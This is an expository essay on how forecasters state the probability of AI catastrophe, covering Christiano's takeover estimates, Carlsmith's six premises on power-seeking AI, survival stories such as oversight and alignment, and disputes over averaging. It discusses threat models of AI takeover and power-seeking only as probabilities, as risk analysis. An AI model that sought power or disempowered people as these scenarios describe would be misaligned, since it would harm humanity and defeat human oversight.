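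Some defended the question by comparing it to asking how to repair a door. If the hinge has broken, the sensible answer is to replace it, and nobody demands the probability that this will work. A critic replied that someone could have asked in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would prevent a German invasion of France over the next 50 years, and no answer would have been guaranteed to work. The critic would have asked which policies best supported peace, and how. That approach seems right for AI as well, since people understand AI much less well than they understand doors.

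Another participant wanted numbers that depended on both the policy and the facts about misalignment. Suppose there is a 40% chance that superintelligence is hard to control. If it is hard, the risk is 80% in a race and 30% with a slowdown. If it is easy, the risk is 10% in a race and 4% with a slowdown. Slowing down then removes

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 6 = 20 + 3.6 = 23.6 points

on average, but nearly all of that comes from the hard case. A government with these estimates would have good reason to find out which case it was in, because a slowdown that was worth 50 points in one would be worth only 6 in the other. Figures for the policy alone would hide this.

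### What one company's delay achieves

Most decisions are much smaller than a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

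Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The group was keener on waiting periods, in which a company waits before using each new frontier model for AI research. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

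| Action | What it postpones | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
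| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The figures for waiting periods apply if companies maintain those periods throughout the time of rapid progress, while the pretraining delay happens once. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he had earlier hoped to gain.

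These estimates are in days, while an estimate of the effect on risk would be in percentage points. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how much each day of delay lowers the risk. Suppose an extra year would lower the risk of extinction by 10 points, with each day contributing equally. A delay of two and a half days would then lower the risk by about 0.07 points, and one of 126 days by about 3.5 points. By the arithmetic Gowers used, even 0.07 points amounts to more than five million expected lives. But these results depend on the assumed 10 points, which doesn't come from the AI Futures Project's model.

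An estimate of one action's effect can be right despite mistakes that would make a p(doom) badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, until recently gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029, and now thinks 2027 is likely. That change is far larger than the estimated delay of a few days. But the delay is the difference between two runs of one model, with and without Anthropic's decision, so an error that moves both dates by the same amount doesn't affect it. An error about how much pretraining matters to progress would change the estimate.

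The figure of two to three days measures only delay, so it leaves out the benefits of what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, the benefit could be far greater than that of reaching dangerous capabilities a few days later. Christiano's case for a pause rests on this kind of benefit.

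## The proposal to separate outcomes, dates and degrees of harm

A forecaster who names a policy still has to say which disaster the estimate covers, and by when. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* invented a conversation to show how people misunderstand each other when the disaster isn't specified. Alice and Bob both think people will very probably lose control of their future to AI, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and says 90%. Bob, who doesn't, says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects people to stay in control, when he thinks loss of control is 95% likely and is willing to accept it. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether losing control would be tolerable.

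King's list of meanings, which mixes dates with conditions, also includes the chance that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as a person). Each version depends on different facts. The chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years depends heavily on whether large language models can become AGI, but that question hardly affects the risk once AGI exists. That later risk depends partly on whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence. An estimate of the risk from superintelligence can assume that superintelligence exists, so it depends mainly on how hard superintelligence is to align.

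### Christiano's overlapping outcomes

Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023, after people misread numbers he had quoted on a podcast. His three main figures were a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI (AI that makes human labour obsolete), and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within the same ten years.

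These add up to 88%, but adding them makes no sense, because the outcomes overlap. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeovers. The other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism during the rapid change that AI brings. The 46% includes everything in the first two figures, plus 15 points for other ways of ruining the future, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. Subtraction gives a list without overlaps:

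| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the takeover figure had no deadline, though Christiano thought nearly all of that risk fell within the same ten years.

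He could truthfully have given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom), depending on which outcome the questioner meant. He warned that his numbers were imprecise, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. That twofold variation is smaller than the difference between his lowest and highest answers, which is about fourfold.

Even "takeover" covers very different futures. Christiano uses it to mean a world governed by AI systems that neither share our values nor care a lot about helping us, and he allows that people might live through it and that the result might not be terrible. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define doom as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. If AI systems held political control but left people a good deal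 of freedom in their private lives, Christiano would call it a takeover, but the three philosophers would say humanity had survived.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to date. People could lose influence bit by bit, as AI systems outcompete them in the economy and shape what they believe, without any AI system or person seizing power. There might be no single year in which it happened, so a forecast with a deadline would also need a threshold, such as the point at which people could no longer reverse the change.

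### Rule by a few people

AI systems that do exactly what their owners want could also produce a disaster if very few people own them. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem in time. Torges counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it.

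Torges gives a range for each route by which this could happen and adds up the midpoints. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which gets 2–10% and so contributes 6 points. The other is a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. The routes in which company leaders act without a government add up to only about 8 points, because governments can notice a domestic company growing too strong and step in. The ranges combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Torges also assumes a 70% chance that one country could gain enough of an edge to dominate all the others, and says a different figure could change the total significantly.

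Nobody should add this 23% to Christiano's 22%. Torges assumes that people have solved alignment, while most takeovers happen in worlds where they haven't. To combine the two kinds of risk, a person first has to say how likely Torges's conditions are. Someone who gives superintelligence this century an 80% chance, and solved alignment a 60% chance if it arrives, would put the unconditional risk of rule by a few at

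0.8 × 0.6 × 23% ≈ 11%.

Suppose that better research raises the chance of solving alignment from 60% to 70%. The risk of rule by a few then rises to about 13%, because more futures contain obedient superintelligence that someone could seize. The research would probably still be worth doing, since it could cut the risk of AI takeover by as much as eight points. But the increased risk of rule by a few would offset a quarter of that gain, and a forecaster who estimated only the risk of takeover would miss this.

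Torges leaves out cases where power concentrates without anyone deliberately taking it, so the 23% doesn't cover gradual disempowerment either.

### How the horizon changes the answer

Suppose Eve thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. She also thinks that, whenever it arrives, there is a 30% chance it soon kills everyone. Without changing her beliefs, she could put the risk of extinction at 6% by 2030, 18% by 2050 or 27% by 2100, ignoring the short gap between arrival and disaster.

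King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI *ever* kills us. Removing the time limit makes little difference to Eve's estimate, which can't go above 30% because she thinks the danger passes once humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligence. Finn thinks that the danger never passes and that AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year. His risk is just under 10% over a decade, 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. If they both give estimates for the next decade or so, Eve may well sound more worried than Finn, even though he thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity eventually.

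Cappelen and colleagues use a horizon of a few thousand years, which makes some reasons for hope look much weaker. For example, they consider the possibility that AI systems keep trying to destroy humanity and keep failing through luck. People might survive this way for a decade, but over millennia they would have to be lucky again and again.

A longer forecast horizon can only raise the chance of a catastrophe within it, but a later arrival date for the technology may lower the risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI puts the risk by 2070 at 77% or more, but he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. He can consistently say that the risk by 2100 is higher than the risk by 2070 and that delaying AGI would make everyone safer.

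Dates often matter to decisions. A programme that trains safety researchers for ten years is close to useless if most of the danger comes before 2030, but it might be one of the best things to fund if most of the danger comes after 2050.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Other forecasters split the path to disaster into steps. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy, and that plan with a good understanding of how power works. It has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and he estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true.

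| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
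| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He didn't give new figures for the premises, but readers can use the old ones to narrow down what changed, which they couldn't do if he had published only a single p(doom). Raising any one of the first, second, fourth or sixth premises to 100% would leave the total below 8%. To pass 10% with a single change, he would have had to raise either the third or the fifth from 40% to about 78%. Otherwise he must have raised more than one premise, or become more worried about catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

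The premises also help locate disagreements. Soares used a shorter version with three premises, which Carlsmith had put in an appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically | 20% | 95% |
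| All three | About 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times as large. His higher estimate for the first premise contributes a factor of only 1.3, the second contributes 2.7, and the third nearly 5. So the two disagree little about when the technology will arrive, and most about whether people could stop misaligned systems already in use.

The sixth premise in the long version is partly a question of values. Carlsmith gave it 95%, but in 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, gave it 40%. Some of that gap may come from different expectations about what the AI systems would do with the world. But two people who agreed about that could still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe, as Alice and Bob might.

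### Why multiplying steps can give too low a total

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance of winning it. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, cites this as an example of a mistake he thinks is common. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

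The main error, according to Yudkowsky, is a failure to imagine how much each success should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, with a 39% chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage was then

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 39% ≈ 50%,

just as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six was

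0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.39⁶ ≈ 15%,

about nine times what a forecaster gets by multiplying 50% by itself six times. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably a strong one, and should have about an 83% chance of passing the other two.

The same thing could happen with Carlsmith's premises. If misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, either the systems are more capable than expected or governments and companies are worse at responding, and both make disempowerment more likely. Carlsmith agrees that things would look dire by that point, and gives the fifth premise a probability of 40%. It is hard to judge whether 40% is high enough, because he had to imagine a surprise he hadn't yet experienced.

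Yudkowsky adds that people avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90% each give a total probability of 35%, and thirty give 4%. Finally, a list of steps usually describes only one way an event could happen. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his total a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for AI systems that seek power without fitting all six premises, and he leaves out other dangers, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

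The word "fallacy" is too strong here. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's calculation about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman points out that his probabilities were conditional from the start. For instance, he thought it unlikely that reviving someone as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a society that could do it would probably have very cheap computers. He admits that it is hard to imagine earlier surprises fully, and that the many categories for "other" problems in his first version added up to a 75% chance of failure. But businesses routinely use the same method to estimate how many people will complete each step of becoming a customer, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. He also objects that two examples can't show whether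 the method usually helps or hurts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered the best forecasters using the method all the time.

Carlsmith answers that a short argument can hide steps just as a long one can multiply them, and that some events do require many things to happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises and then in positive terms, asking how likely humanity was to be fine. Every version put the probability of catastrophe at about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less concedes, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately chose figures that agreed.

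The superforecasters' answers offer a slightly better test. Multiplying their median figures for the six premises gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in this direction. However, the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' individual products, so some of the gap may be an artefact of the calculation.

### Survival stories

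Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | What people should do if it is the best hope |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI becoming powerful enough | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
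| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | Research alignment, and treat AI systems well |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Build tools for monitoring, and prevent accidents |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the calculation multiplies the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets one in ten thousand. Moderate disagreements about each story turn into an enormous one about the total, with the pessimist's risk of destruction 6,561 times the optimist's. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as the ratio between the chances of survival, which differ by a factor of only about three.)

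They hope to shift the burden of proof to sceptics. Sceptics usually look for a weak link in a story about how AI destroys humanity, and most such stories have one. With the four survival stories, sceptics have to say which one they rely on, and each has serious problems. A ban, for example, would need the whole world to cooperate and would have to last thousands of years.

Multiplying the chances that each survival story fails is useful, but it can make the risk look too high. The total is too high if "AI Survival Stories" has missed a way for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith's is too low if he has missed a way for AI to cause a catastrophe. "AI Survival Stories" considers other possibilities, including people merging with AI and rival AI systems holding one another in check, and treats most of them as special cases of alignment or oversight. It also says there is no obvious reason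 why adding further stories would justify strong optimism. That seems right as a reply to an optimist who puts the risk at one in ten thousand, but it gives much less support to the paper's conclusion that the risk is at least 5% or so. If someone gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of working and adds a fifth with a 25% chance, the risk falls from 6.25% to 4.7%.

Adding escape routes too freely has the opposite effect. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed MIRI's book and listed five. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, 70% that ordinary training makes it safe, 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, 60% that people see the danger in time and shut it down, and 20% that AI can't defeat humanity anyway. The risk that remains is

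0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

An alignment researcher at MIRI replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was the multiple-stage fallacy again. The blogger had anticipated the charge and said that each figure assumed the earlier ways of avoiding doom had failed. But the two 70% figures look hard to defend together. If ordinary training failed to make superintelligence safe, that would be evidence that alignment is difficult, which should lower the chance that better methods succeed. Lowering that chance from 70% to 30% raises the total risk from 2.6% to 6%.

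The researcher also showed that the same method can produce a high probability of doom. Humanity has to survive every one of the next hundred years to survive the century, and a 99% chance of surviving any single year may seem reasonable. Multiplying those hundred guesses gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance of doom. If each guess is slightly too low, the method makes the outcome that requires every step look too unlikely, whether that outcome is doom or survival.

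Adding estimates to get a total has a similar weakness. If Torges's estimates for ten separate routes were each one point too high, the total would be ten points too high.

### When a split should change a decision

Splitting a risk into parts changes what someone should do if the available actions affect the parts differently, or if the person cares about some parts more than others. Otherwise it only makes discussion clearer.

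Christiano distinguished takeovers that kill most people from takeovers that don't. He said it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to his own priorities, because he worked on preventing takeover, which would prevent both outcomes. For Bob, who would accept disempowerment but presumably not extinction, the distinction could determine whether to build AI at all.

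The split between takeover and everything else matters more. Eliminating AI takeover would not lower Christiano's 46% by the full 22 points, because some of the futures that avoided takeover would go wrong in other ways. The 78% of futures without a takeover already include 24 points of ruined futures, or about 31% of them. If the futures saved from takeover went wrong at the same rate, the total would fall from 46% to 31%, leaving two thirds of the original risk. One reader noted that Christiano's 15 points for other ruined futures were not far below his figure for takeover, although far fewer people were working on them, and suggested that working on them might be an unusually good way to help.

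Different survival stories can even support opposite actions. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should let such accidents happen, since preventing one certainly saves lives and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. But they think people hoping for a ban have some reason to prefer laws that hold AI companies liable after an accident over licences that companies must obtain before releasing a product, while people hoping for oversight have reason to prefer the licences.

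## The proposal to give a range or a full distribution

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has given his p(doom) as 10–90%. Many people think a range is more honest than a single figure, because nobody knows enough about the risk to tell 20% from 25%. Others would go further and publish a full distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. But "distribution" has several meanings in discussions of AI risk.

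### Three things called a distribution

A distribution can describe one person's uncertainty about how dangerous the world is. For example, someone might not know whether superintelligence is hard to control, and think the risk is high if it is and low if it isn't.

A distribution can also describe how the risk is spread over future years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a monthly hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a month if none has happened yet. A steady hazard of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. In an example Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, 18 months of development at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe. A steady hazard of about 7.7% a month would give the same total, but in Gan's model the hazard rises with the abilities of the AI systems, so the later months are far more dangerous than the early ones. People need this kind of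 distribution to decide when to act. The risk can be spread very unevenly over time even if the forecaster has no doubt about any month's figure.

Finally, a range can describe how much experts disagree. For *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, Bardoonii (2026) searched 392 podcast episodes for people's estimates. The range in the title covers different people's estimates rather than one person's uncertainty. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave 90–99%, a narrow range at the top. LeCun's figure of below 0.01% falls outside the title's range because the podcasts mostly interview people who already take the danger seriously.

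### Why the average settles a single decision

Suppose Gina thinks the risk of doom is 10% whatever turns out to be true about AI. Hugh thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that the risk is 19% if it is hard and 1% if it is easy. His p(doom) is

0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 1% = 10%,

the same as Gina's.

They have to advise a government on whether to halt AI development permanently. Both think that halting would remove the whole risk of doom, but that losing the benefits of AI would be as bad as adding 12 percentage points to that risk. Both advise the government to continue, because they consider a 10% risk of doom less bad than losing those benefits.

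Hugh has no more reason to be cautious than Gina. He thinks the risk could be nearly twice her estimate, but he also thinks it could be a tenth of it, and the nine extra percentage points in one case cancel the nine missing points in the other. The expected harm from continuing is the average risk multiplied by how bad doom would be, so two people with the same average should make the same choice if they have to choose now and agree about everything else.

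### What the spread is worth to someone who can learn more

Now suppose that, before the government decides, a test could show whether AI is hard or easy to control. Gina would advise the government to continue whatever the result. Hugh would advise it to halt if AI is hard to control, losing 12 points instead of 19, and to continue if AI is easy to control, losing 1 point.

| | Gina | Hugh |
|---|---|---|
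| Expected cost without the test | 10 points | 10 points |
| Expected cost with the test | 10 points | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 points |
| Value of the test | 0 points | 3.5 points |

Hugh should therefore support a temporary pause with a downside of up to 3.5 points if it is long enough to run the test, while Gina shouldn't support a pause for that purpose even if its downside is very small.

The test is valuable to Hugh only because it could change his advice. If halting meant a loss of 20 points, he would advise continuing even in the hard case, and the test would be worth nothing to him either. A test that is sometimes wrong is also worth less. If it gave the right answer 80% of the time, Hugh would put the risk at 15.4% after a bad result and 4.6% after a good one. He would advise halting after the bad result, for an average loss of (12 + 4.6) / 2 = 8.3 points. The test would then be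 worth 1.7 points, about half as much as a perfect one.

A person can divide the same 10% in other ways, such as a 10% chance that the risk is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. This split seems to give a much better reason to investigate, but only if the person can find out which case is true before deciding. In a footnote about how to define a catastrophe, Carlsmith thinks it sounds odd to have a 50% credence that one's credence is above 90%, and more sensible to have a 50% credence that it would be above 90% after six months of thought. The second version describes something a person could learn, but the average of the estimates they might reach has to equal their present estimate. If Hugh expected six months of thought to raise his estimate on average, he should raise it now.

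The cases also have to be facts that the decision doesn't change. If Hugh's 19% were the risk when companies race and his 1% the risk when they slow down, the government wouldn't need a test to find out which future was coming, because it could try to make companies slow down.

A regulator also has to write the rules before learning the main unknown in Gan's model, which is how much protection a month of safety research provides. Waiting may be dangerous because AI systems have less protection in the meantime, even if research done later is more productive.

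The average is also not enough for a regulator who wants to guarantee a limit on the risk. In Gan's example, safety research has to make the most advanced system about 57 times less dangerous. This would take about 17 months with all of a company's computing power, if research is as productive as Gan assumes. The company has at most 30 months before it falls too far behind its rivals, so the guarantee is impossible if research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed. A regulator who thinks research will probably be productive enough, but can't rule out that it will be only half as productive as Gan assumes, can't honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the limit.

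### An attempt to simulate Carlsmith's steps

In 2022 Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, tried to replace the single probabilities in Carlsmith's argument with distributions. For *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Respondents assumed that someone invents AGI and gave a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's argument.

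For each of the six steps, a computer then picked one person's answer at random, and it multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times, and Bates treated each product as the risk in one possible world. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no aliens.

A single low answer can make such a product small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. Most of the simulated worlds therefore had a low risk, while a few had a very high one.

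| Way of summarising the survey | Risk |
|---|---|
| People's direct estimates of the total, averaged | 23.2% |
| Average answer for each step, multiplied together | 18.7% |
| Mean of the simulated worlds | 9.65% |
| Median of the simulated worlds | Just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds in the simulated worlds | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of the odds averages the risks on the log-odds scale, so very low risks reduce it a lot. The first two rows also use this kind of average. Bates made 1.6% the headline figure but emphasized the whole distribution more, and concluded that we most likely live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

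### The dispute over which average to use

Readers objected that calculating expected value requires the arithmetic mean. In Hugh's example, the geometric mean of his odds gives a risk of about 4.6%. If halting meant losing 8 points, he would continue on the basis of that figure, although his expected loss from continuing is 10 points.

The survey results have the same problem. About 5% of the simulated worlds had a risk of 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, so if the distribution is right, that probability can't be 1.6%. The median isn't a substitute for the mean either, because it wouldn't change if the risk in each of those worlds rose to 100%.

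Bates had entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the risk at 15% and offered prizes for arguments that would change that estimate. The fund would have treated a fall below 3% as a major change, but a fall to 9.65% was too small.

Bates used the geometric mean to average probabilities across possible worlds, but if a person doesn't know which world they are in, the law of total probability requires the ordinary mean. There is a reasonable case for using the geometric mean to combine several people's forecasts on the same question, and it has done well in some tests of this.

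Finding the mean didn't require the simulation. When a computer picks the answers independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from chance variation. Multiplying the ordinary mean answers for each step gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulated 9.65%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the kind of average Bates used and doesn't occur with ordinary means, so it doesn't show that people had overestimated the risk by ignoring their uncertainty.

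More seriously, the simulation mixes different people's answers. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and another gives each 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the simulation picks each step's answer from either person at random, the mean falls to 0.545⁶, or about 2.6%. That would make sense if their disagreements about the six steps were unrelated. But the pessimist probably gives high answers throughout for a common reason, such as believing that AI will be very hard to control. Silver's calculation about Trump went wrong in a similar way.

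In the actual survey, keeping each person's six answers together gives a mean of 17.3% instead of 9.65%. Removing extreme answers also raises the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates's practical advice is better than the headline figure. If the real risk is probably either low or very high, Bates thinks funders should pay to find out which instead of planning for a middling risk, just as a clothes shop shouldn't sell trousers to fit the average of 1.97 legs per person. According to the simulation, the most useful question is whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to disempower them. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave such a system a 76% chance of succeeding, while the average for all respondents was 57%. However, these figures measure disagreement between people, and nobody has shown that research could settle it in time to affect decisions.

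### What "between X and Y" can mean

The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* advises most people to say that the risk is between X and Y per cent, because they shouldn't be more precise than their calibration allows. It also recommends ranges over words like "probably", which people understand differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* recounts a serious misunderstanding of this kind, in which an adviser told President Kennedy that the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The adviser later said he had meant 25%, but Kennedy thought he meant a higher chance.

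A range of percentages can also be ambiguous. Carlsmith gives two ranges for the same argument, and they measure different things. The first, about 1% to 40%, is how much his total changes when he uses optimistic or pessimistic figures for the premises. The second, about 1% to 10%, is how much his central estimate shifts with his mood and the considerations he has in mind that day.

Other ranges combine conditional estimates. Ann, who put the risk at 5% if companies slow down and 35% if they race, could say "between 5% and 35%". A listener might think she was unsure about the technology, but she has a definite view of each case and is unsure only about what companies will do. Some people respond to deep uncertainty by giving a range because they believe no single figure inside it is justified.

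A forecaster can check a range for next year's sales against the actual figures, but neither doom nor survival would show that the probability of doom was between 10% and 90%. A range also doesn't always help with a decision. If a halt is worthwhile only when the probability of doom is above 12%, an estimate of 5–35% doesn't settle whether the government should accept it.

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends giving the exact best guess and then saying how much it might change. In its example, a person says 0.37 and adds that an hour's thought would probably move the figure up or down by a factor of two. Rounding to "roughly 0.4" loses information and still doesn't show how much the guess might change.

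The objection to this proposal is that precision makes people sound like experts. Someone who says there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan seems to know more than someone who says 10%, even if both are guessing. Adding how much the estimate might change should help, at least if listeners remember that part. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* reports research in which people became less confident in a number when they saw a numerical statement of its uncertainty, but didn't lose trust in its source. That research covered facts and statistics in public communication, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts of doom.

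Gina could follow Lewis's advice by saying 10% and adding that she doesn't expect to change her mind. Hugh could say 10% and add that good research would probably move him close to 19% or 1%. If both said "between 5% and 20%" instead, nobody could tell which one had a reason to pay for the test.

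## The view that no probability can be given

People who think any single figure for the risk from AI is baseless have little reason to accept a range such as 5–35%, because both ends of the range would need a basis too. They often call the uncertainty radical, or Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. They think the honest answer to a request for a p(doom) is "I don't know".

### Knight, Keynes and radical uncertainty

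Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. People can measure a risk if they can calculate how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, as with dice, or estimate it from past records. They can then remove most of the uncertainty by pooling the cases, as insurers do. If a situation is nearly unique, there is no group of similar cases to pool, and people have only their opinions.

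Extinction by AI seems to fit this description perfectly. But Knight also thought that when only one case is at issue, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. They turn their opinion into a rough fraction and treat it like any other probability. He added that hardly anyone treats a decision as truly isolated, because similar decisions will come up again and errors in one may offset errors in another. The exception he allowed was a decision that stakes someone's whole fortune or life. A decision that risks extinction is of this kind, so by Knight's own reasoning the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty should matter less there than in ordinary business.

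The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He called the weather only moderately uncertain, but said there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years. "We simply do not know," he wrote. War began in 1939, so the lack of a calculable probability did not mean it was unlikely.

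Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability. One way they do this is to copy everyone else's judgement, because they know their own is worthless. Hinton did something similar when he lowered his estimate to allow for other people's opinions. Deferring to others is sensible if they have their own evidence, but if they are also copying, the agreed figure is based on very little evidence. Keynes warned that opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently.

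John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the distinction in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. Most economists had abandoned it by then, partly because the philosopher Frank Ramsey had argued that anyone without consistent probabilities can be exploited. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. They spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Kay replies in his summary of the book, also titled *Radical uncertainty*, that sensible people refuse most bets. He doesn't know or care which horse will win a distant Ascot Gold Cup, but no bookmaker can profit from that because he won't bet on it.

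Declining to give a probability is a good answer for a horse race, because nobody has to bet. But a government can't opt out of the risk from AI, because companies will keep building it if the government does nothing.

Kay is more persuasive when he objects to made-up inputs. He says that "different guesstimates of the same thing do not constitute a probability distribution", which is a fair criticism of the simulation that mixed 42 people's answers about Carlsmith's steps.

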